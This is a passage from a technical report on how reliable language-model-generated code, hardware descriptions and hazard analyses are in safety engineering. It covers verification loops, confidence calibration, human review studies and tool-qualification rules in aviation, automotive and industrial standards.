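Developers can also train a model on the kind of work it will do and rewrite inputs it tends to misread. In *HAVEN*, Yang, Teng and colleagues (2025) did both for Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. They divided hallucinations into three types and designed a remedy for each.

| Type | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic: misreading a truth table, waveform or state diagram | Writing "a or b" for a table that means "a and b" | Software turns tables and waveforms into sentences, and the model does the same for state diagrams |
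| Knowledge: misusing Verilog or design conventions | Making a reset wait for the clock when the request was for one that doesn't | Training on about 14,000 examples modelled on textbook exercises and engineers' practice |
| Logical: getting the required logic wrong | Defining the output for one combination of inputs and forgetting the rest | Training on about 5,000 logic problems generated by scripts |

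HaVen used three base models with about 7 billion parameters each, and its training also included about 43,000 ordinary examples. The version based on CodeQwen solved 61.1% of the 156 human-written problems in VerilogEval on the first attempt, compared with 22.5% for CodeQwen itself and 43.5% for GPT-4. Of 44 problems with tables, waveforms or diagrams, it solved 21 and GPT-4 solved 10. It solved only 4 of the 13 waveform problems.

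The knowledge and logic examples added an average of 12.3 percentage points across the three base models, and rewriting the symbols alone added 3.6. Rewriting also raised GPT-4's score on the 44 problems from 22.7% to 34.1% without any training. The paper's table swaps these two figures, judging by its text and other results. Neither method detects errors, so an engineer gets no warning when HaVen misreads a waveform.

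General models have since overtaken HaVen. In *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 solved 85.9% of the problems in VerilogEval's second version and HaVen 40.4%, although HaVen's own paper reports up to 58.3%. CVDP, a harder benchmark, includes modifying, optimising and debugging existing designs. In *RTL-Interact*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded, each solved 51.5% of it with access to design tools. Their own 32-billion-parameter model, trained to use such tools, solved 48.7%.

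Larger models can still misread symbols. *From Mirage to Grounding* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote incorrect Verilog for a small state machine when given the real circuit diagram, but correct Verilog when given a blank image. The prompt included the names of the circuit's inputs and outputs, so the model may have guessed the design from those. Correct Verilog therefore doesn't establish that the model read the diagram.

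Using an exact method, where one exists, is safer than using the model. *ChipCraftBrain* (2026) passes truth tables to a standard algorithm that computes the logic directly. This removes the model's errors for those tables, but the software finds the tables by keywords such as "truth table", so it could miss one with a different label.

### The generate-check-repair loop

In a generate-check-repair loop, the model writes a candidate and a compiler, simulator, test suite or prover checks it. If the check fails, the model receives the error message and writes a new version. The loop ends when a candidate passes or the model has used up its attempts.

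The checker determines which errors can go undetected. A compiler catches invalid code but not wrong behaviour, and a simulator covers only the inputs it runs. Equivalence checking can prove that two circuits behave identically on every input, but *VeriInteresting* (2026) points out that it needs a trusted reference design, which a new project usually lacks. A prover checks a program only against its specification, so revising the specification until the proof succeeds can leave a fault in the program. The relief-valve function passes a test at 9 bar on the first attempt, so the repair loop would stop without changing it.

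Some models can't make good use of the feedback. In tests by Shi and colleagues, tools raised GPT-5.2's score on CVDP from 41.5% to 51.5% but lowered that of CodeV-R1, a 7-billion-parameter Verilog model, from 31.7% to 23.2%. Training can help. When Shi and colleagues gave versions of an 8-billion-parameter model the same 100 failing designs and error messages, the base model repaired 14% in one attempt and the fully trained version 35%. Training also cut the average number of tool calls per problem from 4.7 to 1.7, so the improvement didn't come from trying more often.

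Provers can give useful feedback too. After Tan removed the weakest specifications from the Dafny tasks, training a model over several attempts with the verifier's messages raised its pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. In a separate pilot with the proof assistant Lean, direct repair solved 46.2% of tasks, while a system that split each proof into smaller goals and revised them separately solved 69.2%.

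### What a passing check is worth

Suppose a model writes 100 candidates, of which 10 are correct, and a checker accepts every correct candidate and rejects 95% of the wrong ones. It will accept 10 correct candidates and, on average, 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 wrong ones, so about 31% of the accepted candidates (4.5 of 14.5) will be wrong.

In general, if r is the share of candidates that are correct and f is the share of wrong ones that pass, the share of accepted candidates that are wrong is

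(1 − r)f / (r + (1 − r)f)

With the same checker, 2% of the candidates that pass are wrong if 70% of all candidates are correct, and 83% are wrong if only 1% are correct. A passing check is therefore weakest as evidence on the tasks where the model is least capable.

Repeated attempts make this worse. If a model can't solve a task, every attempt is wrong. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

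1 − 0.95ⁿ

If a checker accepts 5% of wrong programs, the chance that it accepts at least one is 40% over 10 independent wrong attempts and 92% over 50. Suppose a team has 100 tasks, of which the model solves 80 at the first attempt and can never solve the other 20. With one attempt per task, the checker accepts 80 correct programs and, on average, one wrong one. With up to ten attempts, it accepts the same 80 correct programs and about eight wrong ones. The pass rate rises from 81% to 88%, but the whole increase comes from wrong programs.

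Real attempts aren't independent. A wrong program may pass at once if the tests are based on the same misreading as the program, or fail every time if they cover the fault. Repair can also be riskier than fresh attempts, because the error messages steer the model towards whatever the checker accepts. It seems sensible to record the number of attempts and to run a final set of tests that the loop never uses. Confidence scores and acceptance thresholds also need to be calibrated on the outputs of the whole loop, because results for first attempts may not apply to programs accepted on the tenth.

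The same problem arises when software picks the best of several candidates. Yang, Hu and colleagues had nine models each generate ten Verilog candidates per problem. The table shows how often the chosen candidate was correct on the 156 problems in the second version of VerilogEval. For a single output, the model ran at temperature zero.

| How the candidate was chosen | Average of nine models | GPT-5 |
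|---|---|---|
| Single output, no choice | 54.0% | 85.9% |
| Tests by the same model | 54.7% | 78.2% |
| Tests by GPT-5 | 59.2% | 78.2% |
| Tests and a judge combined | 65.1% | 84.0% |
| Perfect choice | 71.3% | 92.3% |

Using GPT-5's own tests to choose among its candidates gave worse results than using its single output. The combined method groups candidates that behave alike on the tests and adds the verdict of a trained judge, which isn't shown the test results. This method didn't beat the single output on this benchmark either, though it helped slightly on a second one. When the judge was given the test results, its verdicts tended to follow them and the choices became less accurate.

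Selecting candidates by token probability was less accurate than selecting them with the tests. For the six open models, the most probable candidate was correct 35.5% of the time, compared with 41.8% for their single outputs.

### Correction triggered by uncertainty

A system could ask for a new attempt only when a confidence score is low, instead of checking every output. This helps only if the new attempt is more likely to be correct than the output it replaces. For example, if 50% of the flagged programs are correct and new attempts at the same tasks succeed 40% of the time, replacing the programs lowers accuracy, even though the low scores correctly marked the harder tasks.

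Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, tested this idea with Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, all far smaller than current leading models. They first compared five signals with correctness on HumanEval:

- the average token entropy
- the model's stated confidence
- the average and spread of token entropy across differently worded prompts
- a probe that predicts from hidden states whether semantic entropy is high
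- the share of several sampled programs that pass the tests, which the paper calls P(True)

P(True) had the strongest correlation for two of the models (0.84 for Llama and 0.78 for Qwen), but it is calculated from the verdicts it is supposed to predict, like the pass share in the security study by Siddiq and colleagues. The other four signals were mostly weak.

For correction, they measured uncertainty only with the probe, because it needed little compute. In the first policy, the model kept writing new programs until the uncertainty fell below a threshold. In the second, adaptive decoding, the probe measured uncertainty before the model wrote any code, and if it was high, the model switched to a slower way of choosing tokens. In the third, the model wrote new programs until one passed the tests, regardless of uncertainty. The first and third policies stopped after at most five attempts.

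| Model and benchmark | No correction | New attempt if uncertain | Adaptive decoding | New attempt if tests fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HumanEval | 39% | 29% | 42% | 45% |
| Qwen, HumanEval | 81% | 77% | 77% | 87% |
| DeepSeek, HumanEval | 61% | 58% | 55% | 87% |
| Llama, BigCodeBench | 27% | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| Qwen, BigCodeBench | 30% | 26% | 25% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, BigCodeBench | 18% | 24% | 19% | 38% |

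In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, by Lalwani, Rakasi and colleagues, retries triggered by uncertainty lowered the pass rate in five of six cases, and adaptive decoding lowered it in four. The abstract gives 11 and 10 of 12 cases, but the full paper's tables contain only six. The HumanEval results cover just 31 problems, so a change of 3 percentage points is a single problem. The evidence that these policies don't reliably help is stronger than the evidence that they do harm. On HumanEval, retries triggered by uncertainty took more than four times as long as using the first output, and longer than retries triggered by tests for all three models.

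Test-based correction helped in every case, but the final score appears to come from the same tests used to decide when to stop. If so, the last column mostly shows how often a model passes within five attempts. On new work, a team has to write its own tests, and some programs that pass will be wrong in ways those tests miss.

Rakasi and colleagues suggest using uncertainty to decide when to run a check that needs more computation, but they didn't test this. The approach seems more promising, because a false alarm would waste some computing time but wouldn't cause a correct program to be replaced. It also fits the security study, in which models could rarely repair the programs that their confidence scores had flagged.

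### Asking the engineer

None of these loops can determine what an ambiguous requirement means. If seven of ten sampled relief-valve functions reset at a dip and three add up the time, a thousand more samples would give a better estimate of how often the model chooses each reading, but someone would still have to ask the engineer which one was meant, and a single question would be enough.

Some evidence suggests that unclear requirements account for many of the errors that remain after strong models have made several attempts. In *LLM-based Hardware Development with Hierarchical IRs and End-to-End Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), GPT-5 solved 146 of 156 problems from the first version of VerilogEval within five attempts. A system that added its own tests and a repair loop to GPT-5 also solved 146. The total rose to 149 when GPT-5 worked from a more detailed specification that the software had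 first derived from the prompt. The paper attributes the remaining seven failures to ambiguous or inconsistent prompts. This is plausible, but it would be more convincing if the researchers had marked the unclear prompts before seeing which problems failed.

The evidence on whether models ask when they should is indirect and mixed. Claude Fable 5 almost always recognised when the traffic manual didn't contain an answer. In the racing-car study, however, GPT-5-mini nearly always tried to name a highlighted component, while the older GPT-4o sometimes said it didn't know. These results are about declining to answer. Asking a useful question is harder, because the model has to notice that a requirement has two readings even though it could write a working program for either one.

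A team can build clarifying questions into the process instead of relying on the model to ask them. For example, the system can ask a question automatically when candidate programs disagree, as they did on the pressure trace with a dip. Project documents may already contain the answer, so it makes sense to search them first.

If every candidate is based on the same interpretation, nothing prompts the model to ask a question, but it can still write out that interpretation for the engineer to review before it writes any code. Each question takes up an engineer's time, so the model should first ask about points where a wrong guess could cause harm, such as whether the valve must open under pulsing pressure. It can usually settle details like the number of decimal places in a log file without asking.

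## What a confidence score can count for in a safety process

A team can compare confidence scores for code and formal specifications with the results of tests and proofs. But no program can check a hazard analysis, so every correctness label takes an expert's time.

### Hazard analyses and safety requirements

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, requires engineers to rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily the driver or others can avoid harm). A lookup table converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A up to D, or into QM, meaning ordinary quality management is enough.

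In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on this work, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their benchmark has 3,000 cases from industrial projects, 1,000 of them for testing. All the cases concern the same malfunction, unrequested drive force, in different traffic situations. Certified safety engineers wrote the original analyses in workshops. Two engineers then reviewed each case and agreed about 90% of the time, and a senior engineer resolved the disagreements.

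Most models identified the people at risk almost perfectly. They did much worse at describing the chain of events that leads to harm, where the best average score was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another model assigned these scores, but they correlated well with engineers' scores. The 0.20 average is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that models write plausible hazard descriptions and are weak mainly at rating risk.

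The risk ratings were poor too. GPT-5.5 had the best macro-F1 for the ASIL, at 0.261. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms for each level, then averages across the levels, so rare levels count as much as common ones. A short list of hand-written rules scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

Accuracy alone can make a dangerous change look like an improvement. Asking for written reasoning before the answer raised Qwen3.5-122B's ASIL accuracy from 24% to 53%, the highest of any model. But across all nine models, the same prompt raised the share of ASIL A, B and C cases wrongly rated QM from 14.9% to 41.0%. QM is common in the data, so a model can gain accuracy by choosing it more often, but each wrong QM removes the special safety requirements for a real hazard. The study reports no confidence scores, so it is unknown whether they would have flagged these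 errors.

One tool that does ask a language model for its confidence uses Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for hazards in how the parts of a system control each other. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), the model carries out the analysis and grades its confidence in each item as HIGH, MEDIUM or LOW. Software checks that the grades are present. The paper's main text never compares the grades with experts' verdicts, so there is no evidence that items marked HIGH are right more often than items marked LOW. Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that no practising safety engineers have independently scored the tool's analyses.

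*Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (Balu, Geissler and colleagues, 2025) describes using GPT-3.5, a long-superseded model, to write safety requirements for Apollo, a self-driving system. For example, if rain degrades the camera's object detection, the requirement must state what shall not happen as a result. Safety experts had written 58 reference answers, but GPT-3.5 itself judged how similar its requirements were to them. Similarity was about the same with and without access to project documents and standards, even though some answers with access added useful safety measures, such as relying on radar or lidar instead of the camera. None of the study's five metrics was a confidence score, and one calibrated to this similarity would not have reflected the added safety measures either.

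Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. Recurring problems included missed rare hazards, duplicate entries and weak countermeasures. They recommend flagging low-confidence output and treating every generated risk rating as a candidate for expert review. They propose a framework for doing this but have not yet evaluated it.

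### Hazards missing from the list

Suppose a model lists 20 hazards for a pump and gives each a confidence score of 0.95, and the scores are perfectly calibrated. About 19 of the listed hazards are real. If the pump has 30 hazards in all, the list misses 11, but the scores would be the same if the pump had only 19, because the model scores only the hazards it lists. The scores therefore estimate precision (19 of 20, or 95%) but contain no information about recall (19 of 30, or 63%).

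Software can prevent some omissions. For every control action, the STPA tool's software creates four entries: the action is missing, it is unsafe when given, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply, so if the pump's start command is on the list of control actions, the model has to consider a start command that comes while the inlet valve is closed. But the model also writes the list of controllers and actions. If it overlooks a maintenance switch that bypasses the valve's position sensor, the software creates no entries for the switch.

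The length of the resulting analysis depends heavily on the model. Given the same instructions for three systems, including an infusion pump, GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. Both models are old, and a longer list may contain more padding. Still, a HIGH grade on every entry in GPT-4o's list would not show which of Claude's entries GPT-4o had missed.

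An otherwise correct entry can also leave out details. Wu and colleagues found that models often described the correct malfunction but omitted a slippery surface, a bend or poor visibility, any of which affects whether a driver can avoid a crash. In one example, the experts described the car as being on a downhill road, while the model described it as being on a straight one. The scenario printed with the example doesn't mention a slope, so the model may not have had that information.

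A second analysis can give a rough estimate of how many hazards are missing. If one analysis finds a real hazards, another finds b, and m of them are in both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ a × b / m

Ecologists use this formula to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If two analyses find 19 and 20 real hazards, with 13 in common, the estimate is about 29, close to the true 30. The formula assumes that the analyses miss hazards independently. If both overlook the same rare hazards, their findings might have 18 in common, and the estimate falls to 21.

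### The argument for reviewing high-scoring output less

Review time is limited, so a team has an obvious reason to spend less of it on output with a high score. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. The team tested the score on work that is representative of its current work.
2. The correctness label in that test matches what the requirement's author meant.
3. The model, prompt and tools have not changed since the test.
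4. Later checks miss different errors from those that get a high score.
5. Reviewers stay alert when they look at high-scoring output.

If all five conditions hold, and the expected loss from an error is below the cost of the review, the team can reasonably review that output less. This argument applies only to what the model wrote, so it doesn't justify spending less time looking for omissions.

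Representative examples for calibration are hardest to find where errors matter most. A project may have thousands of display and logging functions but only a few dozen interlocks, and thresholds calibrated on one kind of task often fail on another. The team can collect labelled outputs from its own past projects and relax review only for the kinds of function that are common in them. This suits display code, but the interlocks stay under full review.

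The label is unreliable if it comes from tests based on the same misreading of the requirement as the model's output. The team can have engineers label a sample by hand, preferably those who wrote the requirements. This helps catch misreadings, but engineers make mistakes too. In SAFARI, two trained reviewers disagreed on about one judgement in ten. A single engineer's labels therefore can't support a claim that only one output in a thousand is wrong.

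Commercial services can update a model or send requests to a different version without notice. Tetteh and colleagues' tool records the model's name, the settings and a digital fingerprint of every prompt and response, so that a team can check for changes afterwards. Changes are easier to detect in some models than in others. In three runs on the same system at temperature zero, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed 128 unsafe control actions each time, while Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 253 with a standard deviation of 17. A different response from Claude could therefore come from a changed model or from ordinary variation. A team can avoid unannounced changes by running an open model on its own computers. If it uses a commercial service, it has to label new samples regularly and recalibrate when the results change.

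### Whether later checks miss the same errors

Suppose that two checks each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, 1% of errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, 10% do. In general, when each check misses a share m of errors, the share that gets past both is

m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With m = 0.1, a correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%, nearly four times the figure for independent checks.

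Two checks can be correlated even if neither influences the other, because some errors are hard for both to find. Suppose each check misses 2% of ordinary errors and 82% of subtle ones, and one error in ten is subtle. Each check then misses 10% of errors overall. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of error, both checks miss 6.8% of all errors (0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82²).

The relief-valve fault is subtle. Agreement among samples, a high confidence score, passing tests and a successful proof can all depend on the same interpretation of a single sentence, so they may not be four independent pieces of evidence.

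Some indirect evidence suggests that different models also miss the same things. Tetteh and colleagues had four models analyse the design of the STPA tool itself, then used a keyword search to check each analysis for 21 principles that such a tool should follow. Claude Sonnet 4 covered 17 of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 15, GPT-4o-mini 12 and GPT-4o 9. Together they covered only 17, so all four missed the same four principles. If their misses were independent, the expected number of principles missed by all four would be about 0.3. Part of the overlap may come from the keyword search, since some principles may be hard to find that way in any analysis.

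A team can reduce the overlap by choosing checks that use different information. A test on pressure recorded from the real tank would expose the relief-valve fault however the model interpreted the sentence, and a review by someone who knows about the piston pump might too. The team can also measure the overlap on faults from past projects. If two checks each miss 20 of 200 known faults, they should share about two misses if they are independent, so ten shared misses would be strong evidence of correlation. Few teams will have records of 200 suitable faults. They could insert bugs on purpose instead, but those may be easier or harder to find than the ones that models make.

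### How people review with scores and highlights

People are not very good at finding errors in generated assertions, even without a score to influence them. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions with assertions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about the functions' results. Half of the assertions were correct. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about as good as guessing. Their average confidence was around 4 out of 5 in both cases.

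At these rates, a single approval is only weak evidence that an assertion is correct. Suppose that 70% of a model's assertions are correct. Programmers like these would approve 74% of the correct ones and 51% of the incorrect ones, so about 77% of the approved assertions would be correct, only 7 percentage points more than before the review. If one programmer's approval is also the correctness label for a confidence score, these mistakes carry over into the score.

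Comments describing the assertions did not improve programmers' accuracy overall. Inaccurate or incomplete comments made programmers less accurate than good comments did, and raised their confidence to 4.25, compared with 3.99 with no comment.

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of showing uncertainty to programmers. It gave 30 programmers three faulty programs written by Codex, a model from 2022, and up to ten minutes to correct each one. Each programmer worked once without highlights, once with highlights on the tokens that Codex had given a low probability, and once with highlights on the tokens that people were most likely to edit.

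| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |
| Other tokens left unchanged | 79% | 81% | 87% |

Highlights based on token probability did not help. They often marked harmless choices, such as the start of a function or a new variable name. Programmers worked significantly faster with highlights on likely edits than with those based on probability, but the differences in tests passed were not statistically significant. The predictions of likely edits were unrealistically good, because they came from other programmers who had already corrected the same three programs.

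In the last row, people with good highlights left 87% of unmarked tokens unchanged, compared with 79% when there were no highlights. This doesn't show that highlights make people neglect the rest of the code, because the 79% includes the faulty tokens that the highlights would have marked. One of the tasks gives a better reason for concern. The program had to write numbers in base 7, but it added an extra 0 to every result, and the highlight marked only that 0. Deleting it made the program pass every test, but the program still failed in an edge case that the tests didn't cover. A reviewer who trusted the highlight would have had no reason to look for another fault.

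Newer tools are designed to make highlights more informative. *HiLDe* (2025) accounts for whether the alternatives to an uncertain token would change the program's meaning, and it explains what each alternative would do. In the relief-valve function, such a tool could mark the line that resets the counter and offer the running total as an alternative, but only if the model had given that alternative some probability.

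Other recent work suggests that information attached to code can change reviewers' opinions of the code without improving their decisions. In an experiment with 34 participants, *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that more detailed explanations increased trust in an AI reviewer, but that people with more trust were no more likely to follow its advice. The experiment didn't compare right and wrong advice, so it can't show whether explanations help people reject bad recommendations. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) reports that a programmer's stated seniority biased code reviews, while disclosing AI use did not. A high confidence score could plausibly bias reviewers as seniority does. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that evidence is limited on how reviewers' approval decisions differ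 between AI-written and human-written changes.

None of these experiments measured how often reviewers missed faults in high-scoring output, so the premise that reviewers stay alert remains largely untested. A team can test it by putting known faults into high-scoring output and measuring how many its reviewers find. The team could also hide the score until the reviewer has recorded a verdict. That protects the reviewer's judgement but saves no time, because high-scoring output still gets a full review.

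### Tools whose errors could go unnoticed

Safety standards had rules for unreliable tools long before language models existed. A compiler can insert a fault into correct code, and a test tool can miss one. The details vary by standard, but the requirements for a tool always depend largely on whether something else would catch its errors.

The aviation software standard DO-178C requires a team to qualify any tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a required process if nobody verifies the tool's output. A companion document, DO-330, describes the qualification work at five levels of rigour. The strictest levels apply to tools that could insert an error into critical flight software. A verification tool that could miss an error but not insert one normally gets the most lenient level. But if the team uses the tool's results to justify cutting back other checks, the required level is one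 step stricter for the more critical software. A confidence score that allows engineers to skip a review seems close to this case.

Under ISO 26262, the team assigns each tool a confidence level, which is unrelated to a model's confidence score. The team first asks whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one. If it could, the team rates how likely the malfunction is to be prevented or detected. A high rating gives tool confidence level 1, which requires no qualification, and a lower rating gives level 2 or 3.

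This complicates the argument for less review. A model that writes interlock code can introduce errors, so its level depends on how likely those errors are to be detected. If engineers thoroughly review everything it writes, they may be able to justify level 1. But if they use a confidence score to shorten those reviews, detection becomes less certain and the level may rise. The team would then have to show that the model, the score or both are reliable enough to make up for the reduced review.

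IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, divides development tools into three classes. T1 tools, such as text editors, have no effect on the program that runs. T2 tools support testing or verification and can miss errors in the program but can't introduce them. T3 tools produce output that contributes to the running program. A model that writes control code would be T3, and software that scores the code to decide who reviews it would probably be T2. For both classes, the standard requires an assessment of how the tool could fail and how much the project relies on it. T3 tools also need evidence that they conform to their specification, which is hard to provide for a model that can write different programs for the same request.

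Regulators have started to apply the same reasoning to AI. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) said that AI tools may not need qualification if their output is "fully and independently verified". If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, EASA wants qualification in proportion to the risk. It also warns that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human in the loop is not enough by itself. If reviewers shorten a review because the confidence score is high, that review would be hard to describe as full verification.

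Detailed rules for generative tools are still being developed. EASA proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, but Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that EASA left generative AI for a later extension. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows that EASA also plans separate work on AI-based tools. In the United States, the FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) covered the agency's own employees and contractors, not the tools that manufacturers use.

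International standards are at a similar stage. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) offers guidance on AI and functional safety but sets no requirements, according to Nemko's *ISO/IEC TR 5469*. Its planned successor is the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, which BSI, the British standards body, describes as covering AI used to design, develop and verify safety functions. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft in April 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*. *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), a set of slides from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, notes that the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The slides also list a new aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for publication at the end of 2026.

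Another presentation at the same workshop, ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), argues that probabilistic output is a poor fit for qualification processes designed for predictable tools, and that a human has to stay in the loop until the standards change. This is practitioners' opinion, but it is consistent with the existing standards.

### Adding review compared with removing it

A team can use a confidence score to decide which outputs get extra review or which get no review. Both uses may rely on the same score and threshold, but a wrong score has very different consequences in each.

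Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 39 errors. One review catches 80% of the errors in the outputs it covers, and a second, independent review catches 80% of the rest. The 100 lowest-scoring outputs contain 30 of the errors if the confidence score is informative, but only 3.9 on average if it is uninformative. The table shows how many errors remain after review.

| Policy | Reviews | Errors left, informative score | Errors left, uninformative score |
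|---|---|---|---|
| Review every output once | 1,000 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Also review the lowest 100 a second time | 1,100 | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Review only the lowest 100 | 100 | 15.0 | 35.9 |

If the score is informative, 10% more review work removes more than half of the remaining errors. If it isn't, the team wastes most of the extra work but is otherwise no worse off. Reviewing only the 100 lowest-scoring outputs saves 90% of the work, but remaining errors about double if the score is informative and more than quadruple if it isn't. To tell which case applies, the team would still have to review some high-scoring outputs.

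Extra review also depends less on the five premises, because every output still gets the ordinary review if one of them fails. It fits the existing standards better for the same reason. Gros and Devanbu designed their line-level scores for this kind of use.

The advantage can disappear if reviewers know the scores and become less careful. In the example, the second review no longer has a net benefit if the share of errors that reviewers catch in the other 900 outputs falls from 80% to about 27% with an informative score, or to just 78% with an uninformative one. Hiding the scores during the ordinary review and using them only to assign the second one is therefore safer.

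Reviewing only a random sample of the high-scoring items can still make sense where errors are easy to notice and do little harm, as in the layout of a maintenance report. The team can return to full review if the error rate rises. For the relief valve, the same policy could leave the fault in place until the pressure first pulses.
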